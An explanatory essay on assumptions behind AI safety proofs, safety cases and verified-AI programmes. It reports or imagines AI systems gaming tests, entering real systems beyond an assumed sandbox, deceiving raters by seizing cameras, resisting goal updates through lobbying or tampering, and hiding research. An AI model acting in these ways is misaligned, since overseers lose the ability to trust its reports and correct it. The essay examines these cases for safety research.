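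Suppose half of all ordinary commands finish within a second. The figure is 51 per cent under theory 1 and 55 per cent under theory 2. One command in a million wipes a disk, which always causes harm. The probability of that harm is 1 per cent under theory 1 and 100 per cent under theory 2. Neither theory is exactly right, but after 10,000 ordinary commands the data will typically favour theory 1 by about 10^21 to one. The cautious choice is then also theory 1, so the guardrail lets the agent wipe the disk.

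Kosoy's approach requires less of a hypothesis. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of essays that began in 2020, a hypothesis can be a partial description of the world. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real environment stays within that set. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

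For example, a hypothesis might be that the nightly backup works with probability at least 0.95, whatever else happens. Suppose a software update is worth 1 if the backup works and −9 if it fails, while waiting is worth 0.3. In the worst case the hypothesis allows, the update is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average, so the agent installs it. The agent has no model of the staff, the customers or the weather, but it will still average at least 0.5 if the hypothesis is true. If the backup works with probability 0.99, the average is 0.9. If the probability is only 0.8, the hypothesis is false and the average is −1.

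An agent can also learn which of several partial descriptions of its environment is true. In suitable settings, theorists can prove that if a description on the agent's list is true, the agent will eventually do nearly as well as that description guarantees. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves bounds like this for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options, each with an unknown set of possible outcome distributions.

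A safety guarantee can rest on a partial description of the environment, just as a lift engineer can test whether a cable holds 100,000 newtons without describing every crystal in the steel. But the description has to be true and strong enough to imply safety. "Anything can happen", for example, is always true but too weak to guarantee anything. Preparing for the worst case can also rule out useful actions. And an agent that learns by trial and error gets no useful guarantee if one early mistake can cause permanent damage.

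### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or give an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

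They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The assumptions in the last column follow from the definitions.

| Level | World model | What someone still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Whatever the training data happened to imply |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | It is accurate for the actions the agent will choose |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people can test against models made by scientists | Those tests cover the relevant dangers |
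| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts haven't missed anything important |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physics | The physical laws apply, and the starting conditions are right |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification is enough for safety |

A proof that an agent never issues a command containing the word "delete" would be at Level 5, since it holds in any world. But the agent could still destroy files by overwriting them with zeros.

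Level 1 is weaker than a high accuracy score might suggest. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 100 plans are all really worth 0, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Although the model is right on average, the plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 2.5, because the planner selects the one the model overestimates most. Wang and colleagues also point out that a model can keep everything it needs to predict reward but lose the one fact that separates a safe action from a dangerous one.

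People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check the system against all of them. This is a form of partial description, and they cite Kosoy's work as one way to make it precise. They also expect designers to mix levels, with a stronger model of the sensors than of the social setting.

The specification and the verifier also have levels. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee is possible only at the top three of the verifier's eleven levels. At the lowest of these three, the developer can stop testing at any time and know how much remains unchecked. The next level provides a sound limit on the probability of failure, and the highest provides a proof short enough for people to read.

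The world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Using the bound also requires justifying the value of ε.

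Their second reply is that accurate models of the world are possible because an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must itself have one. This is less persuasive, because a verifier has to cover every route to harm, not just the one an attacker needs to understand, and a model inside a network may be impossible to audit.

Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. That is true, and it makes the assumptions easier to criticise, but no more likely to hold.

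### Dickson's criticism and the response

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified that bugs in the Perseverance rover's landing software would not cause it to fail, but did not prove that the rover would land safely on Mars. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

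Dickson expects the threats that people worry about most to be too complex to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus will do to someone would require simulating the virus and the person's body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state would be just as hard. Researchers who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compared the biology that such proofs need to a thousand years of progress.

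In social systems, it is also hard to define what to model. A chatbot's developer can't know who will read an answer or where they will repeat it, so it is unclear which people the model should include. It is also unclear what would count as misinforming them, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, argues mainly that the world model need only be sound, not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need the precise temperature or a complete record of the starting conditions. Similarly, a verifier could check whether any protein in a virus can help it through the outer membrane of a human cell, without simulating a body. For a virus with 30 proteins and a cell with 3,000 on its surface, that would mean checking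 90,000 pairs. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they enter cells too.

This reply is effective against the claim that safety proofs always require exact simulation, but it also narrows what the proof establishes. Proving that a virus can't enter human cells doesn't prove that its DNA is harmless, since, as Dickson mentions, someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A commenter on Dickson's essay observed that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a guarantee that a DNA synthesiser can't make particular pathogens. Critics and supporters are therefore partly arguing about different guarantees. The narrower ones are more realistic but leave more of the danger to other safeguards.

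The response also relies on monitoring. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. Nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, but the robot could beat most people. A monitor could compare such a model with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup if the two diverge. The verifier then has to show only that, for perhaps just the next two steps, the main controller will keep the system in a state from which the backup can recover. This works if the error shows up before it causes damage and a safe backup exists. A drone may meet these conditions because it may be able to land, but a virus doesn't once it has spread, because nobody can recall it.

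Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The response suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware, though the buyer then has to trust that hardware.

The two sides disagree less about social systems than their titles suggest. The response accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on individual behavior. It recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, where a useful guarantee may depend only on aggregates such as total demand, not on each customer's decisions.

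### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas has moved away from the physical systems the two sides disagree about. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as programme director. The plan was to show that AI could do valuable work behind verified "gatekeepers", and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only this way.

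In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said the agency had cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and focused its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a total budget of £59 million, on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The plan for gatekeepers had therefore depended on an assumption about developers as well as assumptions about physics.

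Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software, and will finish at the end of 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices.

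The latest call for proposals opened on 4 September. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs while a separate partner tries to break it. The first applicants were due to hear the result by 30 November.

ARIA gave other reasons for the change of direction, so it isn't evidence that Dickson was right about physical systems, but it does mean the programme will produce less evidence on that question. Cybersecurity is a favourable case because software follows exact rules, although there is no complete description of the attackers or the hardware. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

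### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., September 2026), a paper about software written by AI agents, distinguishes two ways a correct proof can fail to produce acceptable behaviour. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the real environment and the model that developers used for testing or proof. A false bridging assumption about the environment is a model gap.

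In one example, an AI system had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. It made the program about six times faster, and the new version passed every test without storing the values. Because the test values were predictable, the program could keep the starting number that generated them and recalculate each value on request. There was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that the program must keep whatever values its users supply, and a model gap, because the tests used predictable values while real users supply arbitrary ones. Less predictable test values would have narrowed the model gap, but the requirement would still have been missing.

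A program can also violate a written requirement in a case that the model includes but the tests miss. A proof can rule this out because it covers every case in the model, but it can't close either of the other gaps.

A gap of this kind led to real break-ins in four incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026. In each, a Claude model was told during a cybersecurity test that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the model entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, but later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about evidence that the systems were real.

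Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it. A manager, for example, may not think to require human approval for large refunds until an agent pays one. A program trained to predict people's judgements doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason that a simulated judge may fail in debate.

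Adding detail to a world model can't prove that the model matches the real environment, because the larger model might also leave something out. Testing in the real world helps, but some conditions are too rare or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet. For example, deploying the system may change how people behave.

This argument limits what anyone can prove about an assumption, but the assumption may still be true and well supported, like the assumption that an inspected lift cable is strong enough.

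People can close both gaps if they limit what they want and which conditions count. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and returns the sum's remainder after division by 256. There are 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so the model can include them all, and one sentence states the requirement completely. The certificate covers only the arithmetic. If people also care how fast the circuit is or whether it overheats, they need a larger model and more requirements, and either may be incomplete.

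For open systems, Krentsel and colleagues recommend using evidence from deployment to revise the requirements, the model and the tests. Developers would release software to a few users first, monitor the assumptions it depends on, and withdraw it if one fails. Under this method, the fast storage program would probably still have lost some users' data before anyone corrected it. Developers can learn from such a failure because they can still try again, so if a system could do irreversible harm, they would have to limit what it can reach before relying on this method.

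## How to judge whether a bridging assumption is plausible

People can have better reasons for some bridging assumptions than for others, even when they can't prove any of them. Six questions help to judge how strong those reasons are, and an assumption can do well on some and badly on others.

### Is the assumption precise enough to be false?

Suppose the company claims that the commands used to train its monitor are "representative" of the agent's commands. Almost nothing could refute this, because someone can always reply that they were representative enough. A testable version would name a period and a measure. For example, the company could claim that over the next month, the total variation distance between the two sets of commands will be at most 0.02. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. So if 10 per cent of the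 training commands delete something, the claim requires that between 8 and 12 per cent of the agent's commands do too.

People often claim less when they are precise. A developer could claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or that the probability of it causing more than a stated number of deaths is below a stated limit. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that the second claim is weaker but may deserve more confidence.

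A precise assumption can still be too weak to help. At a distance of 0.02, 2 per cent of the agent's commands could be of a kind no programmer ever types, and those may be the dangerous ones.

### Can anyone check it without knowing that the system is safe?

An assumption is useful when it is easier to check than the conclusion. Suppose a company assumes that the agent will never issue a destructive command that the monitor labels harmless. This is precise, and safety follows from it immediately, but to establish it the company would have to do all the work of showing that the system is safe. The assumption that the text of a command determines its effect is easier to check, because an engineer can search the machine for links between folders without knowing what the agent will do.

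Kosoy's assumption that the human engineer is safe on every proposal comes close to failing this test. If the company could tell which proposals would mislead the engineer, it could block them.

Circularity can be hard to notice. For example, a developer might check that a simulated judge is honest by asking another model from the same training process, which is informative only if that process produces honest models. Assumptions that are easy to check are also often too weak to support strong conclusions.

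### How fast does the guarantee weaken?

In the exchange with Shah, Kosoy accepted that people who apply mathematics often use false assumptions and hope they are close enough. But Kosoy argued that when the stakes justify the effort, we can do better by calculating how much a violation of the assumption changes the result, then using knowledge from outside the model to verify that the real violation is within an acceptable margin.

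The monitor's guarantee limits errors to 1 per cent if the agent's commands come from the training distribution. If the commands come from a distribution at a total variation distance of η from the training distribution, the limit is 1 per cent plus η. A company that can tolerate 3 per cent errors can therefore accept an η of up to 0.02.

To see whether the real distance exceeds this margin, the company can train a program to guess whether a command came from a programmer or from the agent. Given equal numbers of both, the best possible program is right with probability (1 + η)/2, which is 51 per cent when η equals the margin. If the company's program is right 60 per cent of the time on a large new sample, η is at least 0.2, and the lowest error rate the theorem can guarantee is 21 per cent. If the program does no better than chance, that is much weaker evidence that the distance is within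 the margin, because a better program might have found a difference.

This calculation quantifies what Musgrave called a negligibility assumption. In debate, stability similarly limits how much errors in the sub-claims can affect the conclusion. Other guarantees tolerate no error, or fail abruptly once the error passes a threshold. Even the smallest error in a discount factor can ruin a learned reward function in the worst case, and the agent in the off-switch example stops deferring as soon as the human's error rate passes 10 per cent.

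The analysis covers only the violations that someone put into the calculation. The formula with η assumes that each command text has one correct label, so it does not account for folder links, which can change what the same text does.

### Does evidence from checkable cases carry over?

Developers can test many assumptions only on questions whose answers they know. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes the default practice as training models where developers can verify the answers, using them where developers can't, and hoping that it works.

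A better test is to sort the checkable questions by difficulty and look for a trend. Suppose a simulated judge agrees with careful experts on 98 per cent of questions that take the experts a minute to check, 96 per cent of those that take an hour and 91 per cent of those that take a week. Disagreement roughly doubles at each step, from 2 to 4 to 9 per cent. A developer should therefore expect something like 20 per cent disagreement on questions that would take the experts months, even though the average agreement across the three groups is 95 per cent.

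We have some reason to expect such trends to be unfavourable. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially on tasks that are hard to check. This is based on experience with the systems rather than measurement, but if it is right, success on easily checked tasks will overstate success on harder-to-check ones.

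Checks of single answers can also miss a pattern across many answers. Pfau gives the example of a model that advises researchers and hides a promising line of research from them. Each piece of advice could be reasonable, so a reviewer who examined the pieces one by one would find nothing wrong.

This test cannot establish that failures are very rare. Showing by observation that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would require watching it for more than 100,000 years, or running a great many copies in conditions just like those of real use. The claim that evidence carries over from tested cases to untested ones is itself a bridging assumption. Its best support is usually an explanation of why the same process produces the answers in both.

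### Would an optimiser look for the exceptions?

An assumption that is true almost everywhere can still fail in practice if something searches for the places where it is false. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide to what people want once someone tries hard to maximise it. John Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) illustrates this with a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight.

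Wentworth argues that people can avoid this outcome by finding the "true name" of what they want, meaning a mathematical formulation that still works under heavy optimisation. In Wentworth's example, a device leaks a radio signal, and its designers might require zero correlation between the leak and the secret signal inside. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero because the positive and negative values cancel, but an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows that the secret is 0. If the designers instead require zero mutual information, meaning that the leak and the secret are statistically independent, the eavesdropper can't learn anything about the secret from the leak, whatever calculation they do on it.

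In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, a reader objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero in a real device, and that it never will be. Wentworth replied by distinguishing approximation from generalisation. A measure that is slightly wrong everywhere is fairly safe to maximise. If a score is always within ε of the true value, the option with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best option, because the score can overrate the chosen option and underrate the best one by at most ε each. This limit holds however many options the optimiser searches, but there is no such limit for a score that is accurate on 99.9 per cent of options and wildly wrong on the rest.

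The monitor's guarantee is of this weaker kind, since 1 per cent is an average over commands. To test how much this matters, the company could have a team or another AI system look for commands the monitor gets wrong. If the search quickly finds some, the agent might find them too, but a search that finds none doesn't rule out that a more capable agent would succeed.

Wentworth's test for a true name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that systems that satisfy it have the other properties people expect of the concept. Few concepts in AI safety have passed such a test. Even a correct formulation still needs a bridging assumption. For example, the designers who required zero mutual information between the radio signal and the secret may have forgotten that the device's power consumption also reveals the secret. Wentworth acknowledges that people have solved some problems without true names,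 such as using markets and reputations to get good nails. But people got markets and encryption badly wrong many times before they got them right.

### Can someone tell a plausible story in which it fails?

Paul Christiano's research method is a repeated search for exceptions. He proposes a way to train an AI system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which that training produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to reject the proposal, even if the failure seems unlikely. He then looks for a new proposal that would avoid that failure and repeats the process.

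In one example, an AI system predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the highest-rated plan. In Christiano's story, the system comes to understand the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan that quietly takes control of the cameras and shows a scene more attractive than any it could produce in reality. The raters approve the plan because they see only the video.

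Adding detail tests the story. For example, one might specify that the system changes some configuration files in a way that creates a security hole nobody understands. Sometimes the details contradict one another. Christiano once imagined a system that predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom, then noticed that it would have to simulate its own computer in full, which is impossible. A less extreme version of the story avoided this problem. When a story conflicts with something Christiano is willing to assume about the world, he adds that assumption to an explicit list and rules out other stories that violate it. The method can therefore be used to find bridging assumptions as well as test them.

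The method is quick because it is easier to think of one failure than to find out how often a system fails. But people have to judge what is plausible, and they may fail to think of a story only because they lack imagination. Christiano expected the method to yield convincing arguments, together with years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure, rather than a literal proof of safety. A worst-case standard may also reject methods that would work well in practice.

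A checklist can help people who run out of stories. Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing and that Shimi thinks alignment researchers should question.

| Assumption | Meaning | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The forces a design must withstand have known limits | Nobody knows a useful limit on how capable AI systems can become |
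| Direct access | Researchers can experiment on the thing they study | The most dangerous systems don't exist yet |
| Iteration | People can fail safely and try again | One failure could be a catastrophe |
| Relaxed ergodicity | What usually happens now is a good guide to the future | Strong optimisers make improbable outcomes probable |
| Closedness | The system can be studied apart from its surroundings | An optimiser may use whatever the model leaves out |
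| Newtonian reactions | Interventions have straightforward effects | An optimiser may reach the same result by another route |

Shimi compares the last problem with cancer treatment, where blocking some of a tumour's signalling pathways can make it rely on others. The failures can also make one another worse. If nobody can limit the damage from a first attempt, people can't safely learn by trial and error, so they have to study dangerous systems before any exist.

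Shimi doesn't claim that the six assumptions are always false. For boundedness, for instance, researchers can find a solution that needs no limit, show that a realistic limit exists, or enforce one. Shimi calls assuming a limit only because it makes a theorem easier to prove "not an argument, just a wish". Direct access has improved since Shimi wrote, because researchers can now experiment on agents that carry out long tasks, though not on agents more capable than today's.

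### Repairing an assumption

A developer who finds an assumption implausible can try to repair it instead of giving up the guarantee. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes two repairs: moving the model closer to reality and moving reality closer to the model. If folder links make the monitor's assumption false, the company could extend the model by giving the monitor the state of the file system as well as the text of the command, or change reality by banning links on the machines the agent uses.

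Holtman applies both repairs to an agent whose goals people can update through a terminal. Suppose the agent runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. People plan to change the petrol reward to −2. An ordinary reward-maximising agent may spend resources on lobbying to delay the change. Holtman adds a term to the reward that exactly compensates the agent for any change in expected reward when people update its goals, which removes the incentive to lobby. In simulations, the ordinary agent lobbied whenever it had any influence, and the modified agent never did.

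The proofs cover every environment the model can describe, but the original model assumes an agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves and can compute the best possible policy. Holtman makes the model more realistic by extending it to an agent that learns and has limited memory and computing power.

The model also places the agent's computer outside the world, where nothing can damage it. No real computer is like this, so Holtman changes the physical setup to match the model more closely. The computer gets its own building, emergency power and 5 metres of mostly empty space on every side, monitored by sensors. The agent loses reward if anything enters the space.

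This repair also depends on assumptions. Suppose the agent could gain at most 900 by tampering with its computer, and the penalty for entering the space is 1,000. An agent that expects the sensors to work will stay out. Holtman imagines an agent that has painted pink polka dots on a robot and wrongly predicts that the sensors have only a 0.027 per cent chance of detecting the robot at each step. Over ten steps, the expected penalty is about 2.7, so the agent sends the robot in. If the penalty were enormous, the agent might instead divert all its resources from making cars to guarding the computer.

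Holtman compares the choice of 5 metres with the safety factors that bridge engineers use. An engineer might require the calculated force on each steel beam to stay below a third of the beam's strength. The steel manufacturer can supply good figures for how much that strength varies, but nobody can calculate exactly how wind and traffic will make the bridge oscillate. Engineers settle such questions through what Holtman calls a safety culture, a shared set of rules for deciding when science gives no clear answer. Bridge builders have developed theirs over a long history that includes collapses, while developers of advanced AI have no comparable record to help them choose a factor of three or a distance of 5 metres.

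### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proved risk is a risk on the condition that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it isn't. If A means that the argument is sound, which for a guarantee includes the truth of its bridging assumptions, then

P(failure) = P(failure | A) × P(A) + P(failure | not A) × P(not A).

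Suppose a theorem shows that the risk of a disaster is at most one in a million if the bridging assumption A is true. Suppose also that A has a 5 per cent chance of being false, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. The total risk is then at most 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5 per cent. This is about 5,000 times the limit in the theorem, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that A is false.

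| Proved risk | Chance that A is false | Risk if A is false | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5% | 10% | about 0.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 5% | 10% | about 0.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 10% | about 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 0.1% | about 0.005% |

Better evidence for the assumptions helps here, and so do safeguards that limit the damage when an assumption is false, but a theorem a thousand times stronger makes almost no difference.

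The inputs to the formula are hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues suggest considering separately whether the background theory and the model are adequate and whether the calculations are correct. For a theorem about AI, a computer-checked proof makes a mistake in the calculation very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model is adequate, and most bridging assumptions are about the model.

Past error rates give a rough idea of how often careful people are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results. High stakes don't prevent such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists tested a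 nuclear bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because of a reaction involving lithium-7 that their model left out.

None of these figures measures how often assumptions about AI systems are false. The mistake in the first published theorem on prover-estimator debate shows that errors occur in this field too, but one case doesn't give a rate. A developer may only be able to estimate a range, but the formula is still informative. Even if the chance that A is false is only 0.5 per cent and the risk in that case is only 1 per cent, the total risk is about 50 times the proved one in a million.

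The risk if A is false is usually the hardest number to estimate, but experiments can help. The company could deliberately put misleading links on an isolated machine and count how often file permissions or backups prevent lasting damage. This would help estimate the risk from that one violation, but not from violations nobody has imagined.

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt about an argument could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it. But if an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, they reply, almost any other estimate will be higher. They also apply the formula to their own work. Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion and their method raises it to one in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is wrong should still estimate about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

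### Recording assumptions and doubts

Developers can record all this in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* that developers using Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, state precise claims about the system and its environment, connect them to evidence by argument, and mark some claims as assumptions. They also record defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) note in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that the people who check a safety case are fallible and prone to confirmation bias, which is a good reason to ask someone to look for faults.

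*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes defeaters that rebut a claim from defeaters that undercut it. If the claim is that the agent's commands are within 0.02 of the training commands, a program that tells them apart 60 per cent of the time rebuts it, because this is evidence that the distance is larger. Learning that the company compared commands from only one quiet week undercuts the claim, because the evidence no longer supports it, though it may still be true. The developers have to answer each defeater, change the system or the claim, or openly accept the remaining doubt.

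Counting defeaters is a crude way to measure confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means developers have resolved nine of the ten defeaters they identified. The tenth might be trivial or the only one that matters. Finding five more defeaters also lowers the score, even though the developers now understand their system better.

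Probabilities are more informative but harder to justify. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. For 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, each component needed about 99.3 per cent. If the components are independent, their joint probability is 0.993^7, or 95.2 per cent. If they are not, the chance that at least one fails is still at most 7 × 0.7 per cent, or 4.9 per cent. With 50 components, each would need about 99.9 per cent. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about the future.

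Barrett and colleagues also tried a new way to obtain the numbers, which was to replace the experts in the Delphi method with language models. In that method, a panel of experts make estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise. Using models makes the procedure easier to repeat and inspect, but the estimates can still be wrong, especially if all the models learned the same mistake from similar training data.

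The exercise may be more useful for deciding what to investigate than for producing a final figure. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to be right, how much they would damage the argument, and how much work they would take to settle. They recommend including people from outside the company in the search for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

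### When several arguments are better than one

Each additional claim that a conclusion depends on lowers confidence in it, but a separate argument for the same conclusion can raise confidence. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls arguments complementary if the conclusion needs all of them, and alternative if each supports the conclusion on its own.

Suppose two alternative arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of being unsound. If they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25 per cent. If they instead share an assumption that has a 2 per cent chance of being false, and are otherwise independent, the chance that both are unsound is about 2.1 per cent. Adding more arguments that share the assumption could not bring the chance that all are unsound below 2 per cent.

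The company could easily make this mistake. It might have a monitor and a human reviewer who both judge commands by their text, so a misleading folder link could fool both. File permissions are a better second safeguard because they limit what a command can delete, regardless of its text. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a way to calculate confidence that accounts for how independent and diverse the claims are, but someone still has to find out what the claims have in common.

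Particle physicists used alternative arguments when people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. As Ord and colleagues describe it, physicists argued in 2008 that any such black hole should quickly decay. If that was wrong, it should at least keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes, with visible effects. If that was wrong too, it would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a kind that would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

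Each of these arguments covers part of the risk left by the one before, although all of them depend on current physics. Ord and colleagues found the analysis impressive but wanted more work on the chance that it was flawed. The safety argument for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had a gap that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed only after the collider had run for five years. The argument used the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people can only observe a planet that has survived.

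### Criticism from safety engineers

Alignment researchers borrowed safety cases from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that they left out much of what makes the method work. In those industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and revise it until the system goes out of use. Alignment safety cases mostly try to show that a finished model is safe to release. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because the aircraft didn't crash in tests.

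Feakins and colleagues also criticize how alignment researchers construct the arguments. One template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence, but includes no argument for why that evidence is enough. A bridging assumption can go unnoticed when a step like this is missing. Feakins and colleagues recommend starting with a systematic list of hazards, recording what developers did about each one at every stage, and naming someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

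The criticism doesn't apply equally to every proposal. In the debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the company continues training the agent while using it, and the safety case openly lists some assumptions for which nobody has proposed evidence. But the criticism still matters for bridging assumptions, because they can become false after release. If the company updates its agent in March, a comparison of commands from January may no longer apply. Engineers who maintain a safety case would have to repeat the comparison.

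Older methods won't transfer completely. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative techniques, including formal verification, to be hard to apply to general-purpose neural networks. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) add that most safety cases for frontier AI cover a model separately from the setting where people will use it, so they can miss hazards that arise from the combination of the two.

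Safety cases also have a mixed record in the industries that invented them. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that requiring safety cases makes industries safer, and that people adopt them mainly because the approach seems sensible.

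## Whether realistic assumptions for safety proofs can be found

Methods for judging assumptions are of little use if all the candidates are bad. Rohin Shah expected something close to this in the 2020 exchange with Vanessa Kosoy. Shah had no quarrel with theory in general, only with theoretical guarantees of safety. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof that an AI system is safe in a complicated environment needs assumptions about that environment.
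2. Someone has to be able to write those assumptions in mathematics.
3. Informal assumptions, such as "a human thinking for a day is safe", are more often true than the ones people can write in mathematics.
4. So at least one bridging assumption in a safety proof will probably be implausible.

### The bridge and the resonance

Shah gave the example of a designer who assumes that no force on a bridge will exceed some value K, proves that the bridge will stand, and builds it. The bridge then collapses through resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm add up to a large movement. The designer had never thought of resonance and had considered only wind and traffic when setting K. Shah concluded that where many things interact, people can either do without a proof or accept one with unrealistic assumptions.

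Kosoy replied that a designer doesn't have to think of resonance, because it follows from the equations of motion of even the simplest oscillator. A steady force F bends a beam by a distance F/k, where k is the beam's stiffness. If the same force goes back and forth at the beam's natural frequency, the beam moves by F/(2ζk), where ζ measures how quickly its vibrations die down. When ζ is 0.01, that is 50 times as far. So if a proof covers only steady forces up to K, the beam could still collapse under a rhythmic force of little more than K/50. But a designer who starts from the equations of motion, and assumes limits on both the size and the rhythm of the outside forces, gets a proof that covers resonance.

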